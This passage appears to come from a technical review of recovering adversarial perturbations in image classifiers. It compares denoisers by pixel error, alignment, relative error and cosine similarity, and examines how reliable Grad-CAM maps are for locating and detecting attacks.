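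Denoiser A removes half of the attack. Denoiser B removes all of it but adds an error of length 0.6 that is orthogonal to the weights, so the error doesn't change the score. Denoiser C subtracts the attack twice. The cosine in the table measures how closely the direction of the estimated perturbation matches that of the true one, and equals 1 when the directions are the same.

| Denoiser | Error length | Score of benign estimate | Score of adversarial estimate | Cosine |
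|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the image unchanged | 0.30 | −2 (fails) | +1 (fails) | undefined |
| A: removes half the attack | 0.15 | −0.5 (fails) | −0.5 (passes) | 1 |
| B: removes the attack, adds an orthogonal error | 0.60 | +1 (passes) | −2 (passes) | 0.45 |
| C: subtracts the attack twice | 0.30 | +4 (passes) | −5 (passes) | 1 |

Denoiser A has the smallest error and is the only one of the three to fail a test. Denoiser B passes both, although its output is twice as far from the original as the attacked image was. Its perturbation estimate has a length of 0.67, against 0.3 for the true perturbation, so most of the estimate is not the attack. Logit distance would not reveal this either, because both of B's scores are exactly right. Denoiser C has the same reconstruction error as the attacked image, yet it passes both tests comfortably.

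The error r affects the labels only through w·r, where w is the list of weights. It changes the benign score by w·r and the adversarial score by −w·r. The benign estimate passes if w·r is above −1, and the adversarial estimate passes if w·r is above −2. In 100 dimensions, the error can vary freely in the 99 directions perpendicular to w without changing either score.

Real image classifiers are not linear, but they may be nearly linear around a given image. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, propose that a slightly altered image is adversarial if the change along an adversarial direction exceeds a threshold. Changes at right angles to that direction have little effect. Their experiments on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier supported this as an approximation, though the decision boundary deviated slightly from flat.

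Gong and colleagues' results also show that pixel error and labels are only loosely connected. They tested a denoiser, trained only to reduce pixel error, on four variants of PGD that differed in step size and in whether the attack began from a random point. Reconstruction error ranged only from 5.94 to 5.99, but benign alignment ranged from 40% to 61%.

### Attacks that overshoot

Which of the two alignment tests is harder depends on the attack. Let the clean image have a score of a and the attacked image a score of −b, and suppose a denoiser removes a fraction p of the attack and changes nothing else. In the linear classifier,

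- the benign estimate passes if p > b/(a + b)
- the adversarial estimate passes if p > a/(a + b)

In the example above, a is 1 and b is 2. The denoiser has to remove more than two thirds of the attack to restore the label, but a third is enough for the perturbation estimate to work as an attack. Denoiser A removes half, so its perturbation estimate works as an attack but its denoised image does not recover the label.

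If the attacker instead stops just past the boundary, at a score of −0.1, removing 10% of the attack restores the label, but the perturbation estimate works as an attack only if it contains more than 91% of the original. High benign alignment is therefore weak evidence of recovery when attacks barely cross the boundary, as those of DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method often do. High adversarial alignment is weak evidence when attacks go far past the boundary. PGD attacks often do, because standard PGD keeps increasing the classifier's loss after the label has changed.

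Adversarial alignment is also limited in real networks because very different perturbations can work about equally well on the same image. If a denoiser somehow produced a different working perturbation with the same target, it would pass the adversarial test even though its estimate had almost nothing in common with the attacker's.

### The CIFAR-10 test

One of Gong and colleagues' smaller tests shows these effects together. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with ten-step PGD, limited to 8/255, then applied three denoisers trained only on attacked ImageNet photographs. Plain denoising minimizes only pixel error. Denoised smoothing, an earlier defence, also trains the denoiser to preserve the original images' labels. Gong and colleagues' method, class-discriminative denoising, trains for pixel error and both kinds of alignment.

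| Denoiser | Reconstruction error | Error divided by the longest possible attack | Benign alignment | Adversarial alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain denoising | 0.94 | 0.54 | 9.90% | 92.55% |
| Denoised smoothing | 4.50 | 2.59 | 71.75% | 89.70% |
| Class-discriminative denoising | 1.52 | 0.87 | 71.80% | 99.55% |

Plain denoising clearly has the lowest pixel error. But it restored the original label for only 9.9% of the images, about the rate of random guessing among ten categories, while 92.55% of its adversarial estimates got the same label as the attacked image. Denoiser A in the linear example failed in the same way. Most likely, plain denoising removed enough of the attack for the removed part to mislead the classifier, but left enough in the image to mislead it as well.

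The other two denoisers have nearly the same benign alignment, although their errors differ by a factor of three. Their adversarial alignment differs by about ten percentage points. The benign and adversarial percentages give only a range for the share of images that passed both tests. That range is 71.35% to 71.80% for class-discriminative denoising and 2.45% to 9.9% for plain denoising.

None of this shows how much of the perturbation the denoisers recovered. For that, the errors have to be compared with the attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each lies between 0 and 1 and can change by at most 8/255, the length of the perturbation cannot exceed

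(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74

Class-discriminative denoising therefore left an average error of at least 87% of the average attack length. The true percentage is probably higher, because an attack reaches a length of 1.74 only if it changes every value by the full amount. Yuezhang and Wei measured average lengths of 1.03 to 1.19 for four attack methods with the same limit on CIFAR-10. Their attacks targeted classifiers protected by diffusion models, so the lengths in Gong and colleagues' test may have differed. If they were similar, the error of 1.52 was about 1.3 to 1.5 times the average attack length, so the denoised images were on average further from the originals than the attacked images were.

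An adversarial alignment of 99.55% is therefore compatible with an error as large as the perturbation the denoiser was supposed to recover. The estimates clearly contained whatever part of the perturbation moved the classifier, but they may also have contained much else, as denoiser B's did. Denoised smoothing's estimates certainly did, since its error was at least 2.6 times the length of the attack.

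### Errors in images of different sizes

Reconstruction errors are not comparable between images of different sizes, because Euclidean length adds up contributions from every pixel. If each value is off by the same amount e, the total error is e√n for an image with n values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same error per value gives a distance seven times as large. In Yuezhang and Wei's measurements, the ImageNet attacks had a limit of 4/255, half the limit on CIFAR-10, but their average lengths were 3.54 and 3.77, about three times those on CIFAR-10.

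The same problem affects Gong and colleagues' results. Their denoiser's error was 11.73 against the PGD attacks on ImageNet described earlier, almost eight times the 1.52 on CIFAR-10. If the ImageNet images were 224 by 224 pixels, dividing by seven to adjust for their larger size gives about 1.68, so the errors per value were similar. But the ImageNet attacks were also stronger, with an average length of 20.60. Relative to the attack's length, the denoiser did better on ImageNet, where its error was 57%, than on CIFAR-10, where it was at least 87%.

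Averages can also be misleading within one set of images. Gong and colleagues' ImageNet data included PGD attacks with limits from 1/255 to just under 40/255. At 224 by 224 pixels, the largest possible L2 norm of the perturbation is about 1.5 at the lower limit and about 61 at the upper one. An error of 10 would be more than six times the first figure but only a sixth of the second. Averaging the errors mixes these cases, so a low average doesn't show whether the denoiser handled faint attacks well.

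### Relative error and cosine similarity

Two further measures would deal with most of these problems. Relative error divides the length of the error by the length of the attack:

relative error = ‖D(x') − x‖₂ / ‖x' − x‖₂ = ‖r‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

It is 0 for perfect recovery and 1 for a denoiser that changes nothing. A value above 1 means the output is further from the original than the input was. For the four-pixel image it is √3/5, or about 0.35. It does not depend on the size of the image. It is undefined for a clean input, where δ is zero.

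Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths. With δ̂ for the perturbation estimate,

cosine similarity = (δ · δ̂) / (‖δ‖₂ ‖δ̂‖₂)

A cosine of 1 means that the true and estimated perturbations point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular. In the four-pixel example, the true perturbation (3, −4, 0, 0) and the estimate (2, −3, 0, −1) have a cosine of 0.96.

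Two random directions in the space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.1 between the estimated and true perturbations is far above chance. An estimate with that cosine is still poor, because the square of the cosine is the share of the estimate's squared length that lies along the true perturbation. That share is 1% for a cosine of 0.1 and 20% for Denoiser B's cosine of 0.45.

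If the relative error ρ is below 1, the cosine must be at least √(1 − ρ²). An ImageNet image with a relative error of 0.57 would therefore have a cosine of at least 0.82. This figure is only a guide, since 0.57 is a ratio of two averages and individual images will vary, but it suggests that class-discriminative denoising got the direction of many PGD perturbations largely right. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't support the same conclusion, because a relative error of 0.87 would guarantee a cosine of only about 0.49, and an error above 1 would give no lower bound.

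Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, provide the cosines for a different kind of method. They restore labels by attacking the adversarial example again, pushing it away from its current label until the label changes. This requires access to the victim model but no training. They tested the method on seven kinds of attack and three sets of images, with 1,000 images per combination, and it restored the original label for more than 90% of images in every combination. The model had labelled all the original images correctly, so this rate is the same as benign alignment.

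They then reversed the sign of the correction and compared it to the attacker's perturbation. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with corrections computed using DeepFool. The LocalSearch attack changes a few pixels at a time and uses only the model's scores, while HopSkipJump uses only the model's predicted labels.

| Attack | Labels restored | Length of attack | Length of correction | Cosine similarity |
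|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.8% | 0.157 | 0.0003 | 0.978 |
| DeepFool | 99.9% | 0.196 | 0.0030 | 0.778 |
| FGSM | 99.1% | 1.139 | 0.0032 | 0.367 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.1% | 0.468 | 0.0006 | 0.342 |
| LocalSearch | 91.3% | 5.756 | 0.0194 | 0.008 |

The first four have almost equal benign alignment, but their cosines range from 0.978 to 0.342. For LocalSearch, the correction pointed in a direction essentially unrelated to the attack but still restored nine in ten labels. The contrast was sharper on ImageNet, where the method restored at least 99.7% of labels against HopSkipJump, with cosines of 0.011 or less.

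The Carlini and Wagner row shows why a recovered perturbation needs a low relative error as well as a high cosine similarity. The cosine similarity was 0.978, but the correction was about 500 times shorter than the attack. As an estimate of the perturbation, it would have a relative error above 99%, and adding it to the clean image would almost certainly not change the label. Such a small correction can restore the label because the attack stops just past the decision boundary, so removing a tiny part of it is enough. Morimoto and colleagues wanted only the label, so the size of the correction was not a fault in their method.

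Relative error can be calculated from the distances that Yuezhang and Wei report. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, cleaned them with a diffusion model, and measured how far the images were from the originals before and after cleaning. With the standard sampling method, the average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, a relative error of about 3.4. They also report structural similarity, a measure designed to follow human perception, on which identical images score 1. They point out that shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large Euclidean distance even though nobody would notice the shift. But a perceptual score is a poor guide to how well a method recovers a perturbation that was meant to be invisible. The attacked images already scored about 0.965 before cleaning, so a denoiser that changed nothing would appear to work very well.

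Gong and colleagues also use cosine similarity, but they match the estimated perturbation of a new attack with estimates from known attacks rather than with the true perturbation. Other researchers score an estimate by whether a second network can identify the attack from it. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) obtained 85% accuracy with estimates made by subtracting a JPEG-compressed copy from the attacked image, compared with 99.4% with the true perturbations. Souri and colleagues reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10 whether they gave the network the estimated or the true perturbation along with the attacked image. Their estimates may still differ from the true perturbations, because they trained the network that produced the estimates partly to make the attacks recognizable.

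## The attacker's salient region

Gong and colleagues also compare attribution maps, because pixel distances and predicted labels don't show which parts of a photograph an attack relied on. In the attacked image of a ptarmigan, a map for "shower curtain" highlights the areas that push the classifier towards that label.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

The maps come from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a method for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the picture and store each filter's responses in a grid called a feature map. Filters in the last convolutional layer may respond to things as complex as a beak or folds in cloth, and their feature maps still record roughly where these things are. Grad-CAM computes the map for a chosen label c in five steps.

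1. Run the image through the network to get the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, and the logit s for label c.
2. Compute how fast s rises with the value in each cell of each feature map.
3. Average these gradients over the Z cells of each feature map k, which gives the map a single weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aₖ[i,j]
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative totals with zero: I[i,j] = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ[i,j])
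5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

Step 4 drops the negative totals because they probably belong to other categories in the picture.

Suppose one of two feature maps has a 4 in its top-left cell, the other has a 5 in its bottom-right cell, and all other cells are zero. If the weights for "ptarmigan" are 0.5 and −0.2, the totals are 2 at the top left and −1 at the bottom right, so only the top left is highlighted. If the weights for "shower curtain" are −0.1 and 0.4, only the bottom right is highlighted. The same image therefore has a different map for each label, including labels the network did not predict.

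The maps are coarse. In VGG, a common family of image networks, the last grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

### Three meanings of "the region attacked"

"The attacked region" can refer to any of three areas, which can differ completely. The changed area is where the perturbation is largest. The supporting area is the part of the attacked image that most supports the classifier's wrong label. The chosen area is where the attacker decided to act.

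| | FGSM or PGD with an ℓ∞ limit | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Changed area | Nearly the whole image | The patch |
| Supporting area | Usually part of the image | Usually the patch, unless the attacker hides it |
| Chosen area | None | The patch |

An attacker who runs PGD on a whole photograph doesn't choose a region to attack. The algorithm adjusts every pixel, and the supporting area is a by-product of how the network responds. Gong and colleagues produce maps that can show this area, but they describe the saliency region as the areas "that the adversary focused on", which goes too far for the attacks they studied.

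An attack that spreads over the image may also barely move the region that supports the true label. Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat labels still found the two animals, which is possible because Grad-CAM uses logits rather than probabilities. The attack lowered the dog's probability to about 10⁻²⁰. This requires the airliner logit to exceed the dog logit by about 46, but the network can still respond to the dog.

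Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, measured the same effect on 5,000 ImageNet images. After a PGD attack limited to 8/255, the map for the original label overlapped the clean image's map by 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst who looks only at the map for the true label may therefore see little sign of an attack.

A patch makes a cleaner test because the attacker changes only the pixels inside a known square. Subramanya and colleagues placed a 64 by 64 patch, about 8.2% of the image, in the top-left corner of 50,000 photographs, usually away from the main object. With ordinary targeted patches, 76.26% of the map for the wrong label fell inside the patch, so the three areas largely coincided.

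They then added a penalty for Grad-CAM highlighting inside the patch. The share of the Grad-CAM map inside the patch fell to 6.80%, less than a uniform map would put there. The new patches still produced the attacker's label for 77.88% of images, compared with 99.98% for ordinary patches. On two other networks, the new patches succeeded for more than 90% of images.

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the cause of a prediction. That is right if "cause" means the pixels the attacker changed. But each cell in the last layer can respond to a much larger part of the image than its own block, so a patch in one corner can create support for the wrong label in cells some distance away. The map may then be accurate for those cells and still mislead an investigator about where the attacker acted.

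A saliency map can miss a patch even when the patch wasn't designed to hide from it. In a test of patches that each had to work on many images, an ordinary patch aimed at the label "bus" succeeded on 92.6% of images, but 0.0% of the map fell inside the patch.

*SentiNet* (2018), which uses Grad-CAM to find patches, reports more encouraging results. In its tests, hiding a patch from Grad-CAM weakened the attack, and at the best setting only about 10% of patches both stayed hidden and fooled the classifier. The two papers used different attacks, so hiding a patch may be hard in some settings and easy in others. Since Subramanya and colleagues hid patches on several networks, an investigator cannot rule out a patch in a corner that Grad-CAM doesn't highlight.

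### Comparing maps of the estimates

I(image, label) denotes the Grad-CAM map for an image and a label, where y is the true label and y' is the adversarial one. In the running example, y is "ptarmigan" and y' is "shower curtain". The benign photograph x and the attacked photograph x' give four maps: I(x, y), I(x, y'), I(x', y) and I(x', y'). Gong and colleagues compute the same four maps for the benign and adversarial estimates, then compare each with the matching map from the photographs. They call the agreement attribution alignment.

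| Estimated map | True map | What close agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Benign estimate, "ptarmigan" | I(x, y) | The denoiser restored the support for the true label |
| Benign estimate, "shower curtain" | I(x, y') | The denoiser removed the support that the attack added |
| Adversarial estimate, "ptarmigan" | I(x', y) | The perturbation estimate affects the true label's support as the attack did |
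| Adversarial estimate, "shower curtain" | I(x', y') | The perturbation estimate creates the same support for the wrong label |

For the ptarmigan, they print the maps from three denoisers beside the true ones. Each denoiser's four maps share one brightness scale, so a label with weak support has a dim map. They judge that class-discriminative denoising comes closest to the true maps, most clearly for the benign estimate and the label "ptarmigan". Plain denoising did not exactly recover the saliency regions in their examples. They made these judgements by eye, from single photographs.

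For the whole test set, Gong and colleagues use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two maps both highlight divided by the area that at least one of them highlights. If one map highlights 40 cells, the other highlights 50, and they share 30, the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5. They report the distributions of the four IoU scores only as plots, without averages. Class-discriminative denoising has more images at the high end than plain denoising or denoised smoothing, which supports the ranking of the three denoisers but doesn't establish how well the best one performs.

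The paper doesn't state the cut-off between highlighted and unhighlighted cells used to compute IoU, which makes the scores harder to interpret. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around objects, they kept cells above 15% of the map's maximum. A lower cut-off highlights a larger area, and larger areas overlap more by chance. Two unrelated areas that each cover 20% of an image have an IoU of about 0.11, but if each covers 80%, it is about 0.67.

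The plots also have no baseline for a denoiser that returns its input unchanged. That denoiser's score for the benign estimate and true label would be the overlap between I(x', y) and I(x, y), which can be high. The 0.77 that Subramanya and colleagues measured corresponds to an IoU of roughly 0.63 in a version of the measure without a cut-off. The denoiser may therefore contribute little to a good score on this comparison. The comparisons for the adversarial label are probably more informative, because the attack is meant to change the support for that label.

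### Whether finding the region requires recovery

There is a simple objection to using a denoiser for this purpose:

1. The attacker saliency region is the area that I(x', y') highlights.
2. The analyst has the attacked image x' and the victim model.
3. Running the model on x' gives y', and Grad-CAM needs only an image, a model and a label.
4. The analyst can therefore compute the region directly, without recovering anything.

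If the first three statements are true, the conclusion follows. A denoiser could at best reproduce a map that the analyst already has. The adversarial estimate's maps don't help either, because the analyst cannot compute them without the true benign image.

The second statement does not hold if the analyst cannot inspect the victim model. The denoiser would not solve this problem, because the analyst would have to compute every map on a substitute model with or without recovery, and the substitute might respond to different areas.

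The first statement is the weak one because the attacker saliency region should include only areas where the attack added support for the wrong label, while the direct map, I(x', y'), also includes areas that already supported it. Suppose the direct map for "shower curtain" has a value of 8 over pale snow behind the bird and 5 over the bird. If the clean photograph already had 8 over the snow and 0 over the bird, the attack added support only over the bird, even though the direct map is brightest over the snow. The analyst would need I(x, y') to see this, but doesn't have x. The analyst can instead compute I(D(x'), y') from the benign estimate and subtract it from the direct map.

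Recovery also gives an estimate of the true class, which the analyst needs for the "ptarmigan" maps. In Gong and colleagues' main test, about 86% of benign estimates got the same label as the corresponding clean image. The class estimate is useful mainly when there are too many images to inspect by eye.

The benign half of the comparison still has a modest use, which depends mostly on how well I(D(x'), y') matches I(x, y'), only one of the four overlaps. Gong and colleagues did not score the difference between the attacked and benign maps, although that difference is closest to what an investigator wants.

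The benign half of the comparison may not require an accurate estimate of δ either. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023) shows Grad-CAM maps for clean, attacked and purified images on a ResNet-101 network. The clean maps highlight the object, the attacked maps have no obvious connection to it, and the purified maps look basically the same as the clean ones. If this holds more generally, a method that cleans images well could provide the benign map.

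### Whether the maps can be trusted

All of this assumes that an attribution map describes the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this assumption. One replaces the network's learned weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorized them, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same in either test cannot explain what the network learned.

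Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharp and attractive maps, failed, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the researchers randomized several blocks of the network, its map still showed the outline of a bird, although the signs of the values had changed almost completely. A map can therefore look sensible to a person even after randomization has destroyed what the network learned.

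Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later identified problems with these checks in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Random noise scores very well on them because two noisy maps never resemble each other. The paper also showed that strong responses in the lower layers tend to remain influential after the layers above are randomized, so even a faithful map should keep some of its shape. In their tests, Guided Backpropagation predicted better than plain gradients how the output would change when they covered parts of the image with a blurred copy.

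Researchers still use the checks, with these limits in mind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops one of the original similarity measures because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, ran a small check on 40 images. The correlation between Grad-CAM maps before and after randomization was 0.39 when only the classifier layer was randomized and 0.18 when the whole network was. For SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, the correlation stayed between 0.75 and 0.81 until the randomization reached deeper layers.

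Grad-CAM can pass these checks and still highlight the wrong place. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the bottom 24% of the image, then gave it pictures with one animal in that part and another in the part it could use. A correct map would be blank at the bottom. In Grad-CAM's maps, the ℓ2 norm of the bottom part was about 22% of the norm of the whole map.

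The averaging in step 3 causes this. Suppose a feature map has a value of 3 in both left-hand cells, but the network uses only the top row. The gradients are 2 in the top cells and 0 in the bottom ones, so the average is 1. Grad-CAM applies this weight everywhere and gives both left-hand cells a score of 3. A related method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives them 6 and 0. In the experiment, HiResCAM left the invisible area blank, but also blanked much of the visible image. For the ptarmigan, part of the Grad-CAM region for "shower curtain" could likewise have had no effect on the label.

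An attacker can also target the map itself, and much of the research on this covers attacks that leave the label unchanged. *eXIAA* (2025) alters an image using the explanation of an image from the runner-up class. On two ImageNet networks, it disrupted three attribution methods without significantly changing the prediction. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends such attacks to CLIP, which matches images with text, and steers its maps towards a chosen target while preserving its predictions. The hidden patches show that Grad-CAM, which *eXIAA* did not test, is also vulnerable.

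Making maps more stable would solve only part of the problem. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that a very stable map can still point to a misleading region. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical review, also cites proofs that no attribution method can satisfy a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

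For an investigator, a Grad-CAM map is best treated as a lead, which can be checked, for example, by covering the highlighted area and seeing whether the wrong label disappears. Subramanya and colleagues tried a related method, which slides a small black box over the image and records how far the score falls. Patches designed to evade Grad-CAM were less well hidden from this method. They accounted for 31.59% of its map, down from 80.44% for ordinary patches but still well above their share of the image.

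### Saliency profiles by attack

An attack also acts through particular parts of the network. Souri and colleagues, who trained a network to isolate perturbations, separately examined which filters different attacks affect. For each filter, they averaged the size of the error's gradient over the filter's weights, then compared it with its usual value:

saliency of filter k = |average gradient size − μₖ| / σₖ

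Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that average over a validation set. The correction is necessary because early layers have large gradients for almost any image. A saliency of 3 means the gradient is three standard deviations from that filter's mean.

The profiles, averaged over many images, differed by attack. PGD, the ℓ2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and a faint patch attack mostly affected the final layers. DeepFool mostly affected earlier layers, and the ℓ∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack affected almost all layers. The PGD, ℓ2 and patch profiles had similar shapes but different heights. Souri and colleagues found broadly the same patterns in four network designs and two sets of images, although they present the profiles only as plots.

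The differences might reflect how far each attack pushes an image past the decision boundary, since DeepFool stops just beyond it and PGD usually does not. But the algorithm itself probably matters, because the ℓ2 attack, which the researchers ran with no extra confidence margin, also tends to stop near the boundary, yet its profile resembles PGD's more than DeepFool's. The patch profile is based on fewer images than the others, because the researchers used only correctly classified images that an attack caused the model to misclassify. On CIFAR-10, their patches fooled a ResNet-50 on only about one in six of the images it had classified correctly.

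They also traced the most affected filters back to the image. The method exaggerates the saliency of those filters and highlights the pixels that most influence the difference between the real profile and the exaggerated one. On the same classifier, different attacks produced visibly different heat maps. These heat maps are weaker evidence than the profiles because they are example images, with no measure of how consistently each attack highlights particular areas. They suggest that the supporting area depends on the attack algorithm as well as on the photograph and the label. Only the patch attack involves choosing a location, so differences between the other attacks' heat maps cannot show where an attacker meant to act.

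### Detecting attacks from changed maps

Even an imperfect map might help to detect an attack, since a detector needs only a difference between attacked and clean images. Gong and colleagues propose computing one map for the image as received and another after denoising, each for the label that the model then predicts:

I(x', F(x')) compared with I(D(x'), F(D(x')))

Denoising should not change the label or the saliency map much if the image is clean. If the image has been attacked, the label should change from "shower curtain" to "ptarmigan", and the highlighted area should usually move. This comparison doesn't require the original photograph.

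Gong and colleagues call their results preliminary. They give only a plot of how many attacks the detector catches at each false-alarm rate, in which their denoiser does better than denoised smoothing. They did not compare the detector with the simpler rule of flagging every image whose label changes after denoising. That rule would catch any successful attack for which the denoiser restores the original label, including attacks whose support for the wrong label lies over the bird, where the two maps might agree. The maps could still help when the label doesn't change, or when denoising changes the label of a clean image, but the plot doesn't show how often they do.

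Other detectors use attribution without a denoiser. *ML-LOO* (2019) erases one pixel at a time and records the effect on the model. It found that an attacked image near the decision boundary always had a different attribution map from the original. For high-confidence attacks, it also uses the network's middle layers, which still show signs of uncertainty. *PASA* (2024) adds noise and measures how much the logits and attributions change.

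*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha et al., 2019) masks the pixels with the highest attribution. Clean images tended to keep their labels after masking, while images attacked with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's method did not. The paper also found that the features behind the wrong label were more concentrated in attacks that could work in the physical world, which fits the results for patches.

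An attacker who knows about such a detector can try to keep the map unchanged. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) attacked classifiers of time series such as heart recordings, forcing a chosen wrong label while keeping the explanation close to the one for the original class. Ordinary attacks on the same classifiers usually shifted the explanation enough for an auditor to notice, so testing a map-based detector only on ordinary attacks would make it look more reliable than it is.

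## Methods that restore the label but not the perturbation

Most defences against adversarial examples only need to make the classifier give the right answer, but recovery also requires the removed part, x' − D(x'), to equal the perturbation δ. A defence can restore the label by removing a small part of the perturbation, masking it with noise, or adding a second change that counteracts it. In each case, x' − D(x') can look nothing like δ.

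### Denoisers guided by the classifier

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, began with ordinary denoisers trained to reduce pixel error. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with FGSM and an iterative version of it, and trained the denoisers on 210,000 attacked images made from 30,000 photographs. The first was an autoencoder, which squeezes an image through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it. The second was a U-net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail past the narrow layer. The U-net estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image.

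| Denoiser | Pixel error, limit 4/255 | Pixel error, limit 16/255 | Correct labels, limit 4/255 | Correct labels, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 0.0437 | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 0.0359 | 0.0360 | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 0.0140 | 0.0164 | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| U-net, logit loss | not given | not given | 75.2% | 69.2% |

At the higher limit, the U-net trained on pixel loss cut the pixel error by more than 60%, but the classifier was slightly less accurate than with no denoiser. At the lower limit, the autoencoder doubled the pixel error but raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4%. The autoencoder's error was also 0.036 on clean images, so almost all of the error came from detail lost in the narrow layer.

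To find out why the U-net failed, Liao and colleagues followed 30 attacked images through the classifier. At each layer l they measured how far the layer's output fₗ was from its output for the clean image:

relative change at layer l = ‖fₗ(D(x')) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

The perturbation that remained after the U-net denoised the image was small at the pixels, but its effect grew from layer to layer and by the top layer was close to that of the undenoised attack. Gaussian noise grew much less, so the remaining perturbation was still adversarial.

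Their solution was to keep the U-net but train it to match the classifier's outputs instead of the pixels:

loss = ‖fₗ(D(x')) − fₗ(x)‖₁

When fₗ was the logits, accuracy on attacked images came close to the classifier's 76.7% on clean ones. The denoiser also worked for a ResNet that had not been used to guide it, which classified 71.7% of images correctly at the higher limit. A version trained on 750 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories worked on the other 250. A related version, guided by the last convolutional layer, won a 2017 competition among 107 teams.

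But the logit-guided denoiser's images had more pixel noise than the attacked images. This is possible because the loss constrains about 1,000 logits, while an Inception v3 input has 268,203 pixel values, so the denoiser can change an image in many ways without affecting the loss.

Liao and colleagues also plotted the estimated change to each pixel against the true one and fitted a line. The slope was below 1 for the pixel-trained denoiser, which removed only part of the attack. For the logit-guided denoiser, the slope was above 1 and the points were widely scattered. Its estimates were strongly correlated with the attack, so it found much of δ, but it also added changes that helped the classifier. Liao and colleagues therefore call it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

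The attacks in these tests, including those the paper calls white-box, targeted the classifier without its denoiser. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists this method among several early defences that more sophisticated attacks soon broke.

### Denoised smoothing

Salman and colleagues wanted a defence with a mathematical guarantee. They started from randomized smoothing, which makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has probability p₁, and the runner-up has probability p₂. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can then change the result, where

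R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.32.

The guarantee holds because a noisy copy of the attacked image could also have come from the clean image with slightly different noise. If δ is small compared with σ, the two sets of noisy copies overlap so much that no classifier can label them very differently.

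Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes p₁ low and R small or zero. Salman and colleagues therefore put a denoiser in front of the classifier to remove the added noise. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised the share of images with a correct label guaranteed against perturbations of length up to 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The share was 31% when they trained the denoiser on substitute models, without inspecting the classifier. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

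These guarantees cover only short perturbations. At length 1.5 the share fell to 6%, and the ImageNet attacks that Yuezhang and Wei measured had average lengths above 3.5.

Salman and colleagues write that their denoisers "are not intended to remove the adversarial noise". A denoiser that removed exactly the added Gaussian noise would return the attacked image, including δ. In a 224 by 224 colour image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 norm of about 97, compared with an average of 20.60 for the PGD attacks in Gong and colleagues' re-attack test.

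Denoised smoothing used denoisers trained on squared pixel error, on a stability loss, or on pixel error first and stability afterwards. The stability loss has no pixel term. It penalizes the denoiser when the classifier's prediction for the denoised image differs from its label for the clean one. On CIFAR-10, with full access to the classifier, training on the stability loss alone gave better guarantees than the other two approaches. Ignoring pixel error thus helped restore the label, but it is a poor way to estimate δ. This may partly explain why denoised smoothing left such large errors in Gong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, even though their version did include a pixel term.

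### Removing most of an attack

*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (Niu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines how much of an attack a denoiser would have to remove. The researchers used the true perturbations, so they could delete a chosen part of each one without damaging the underlying photograph. Their ResNet-152 classifier labelled 79% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

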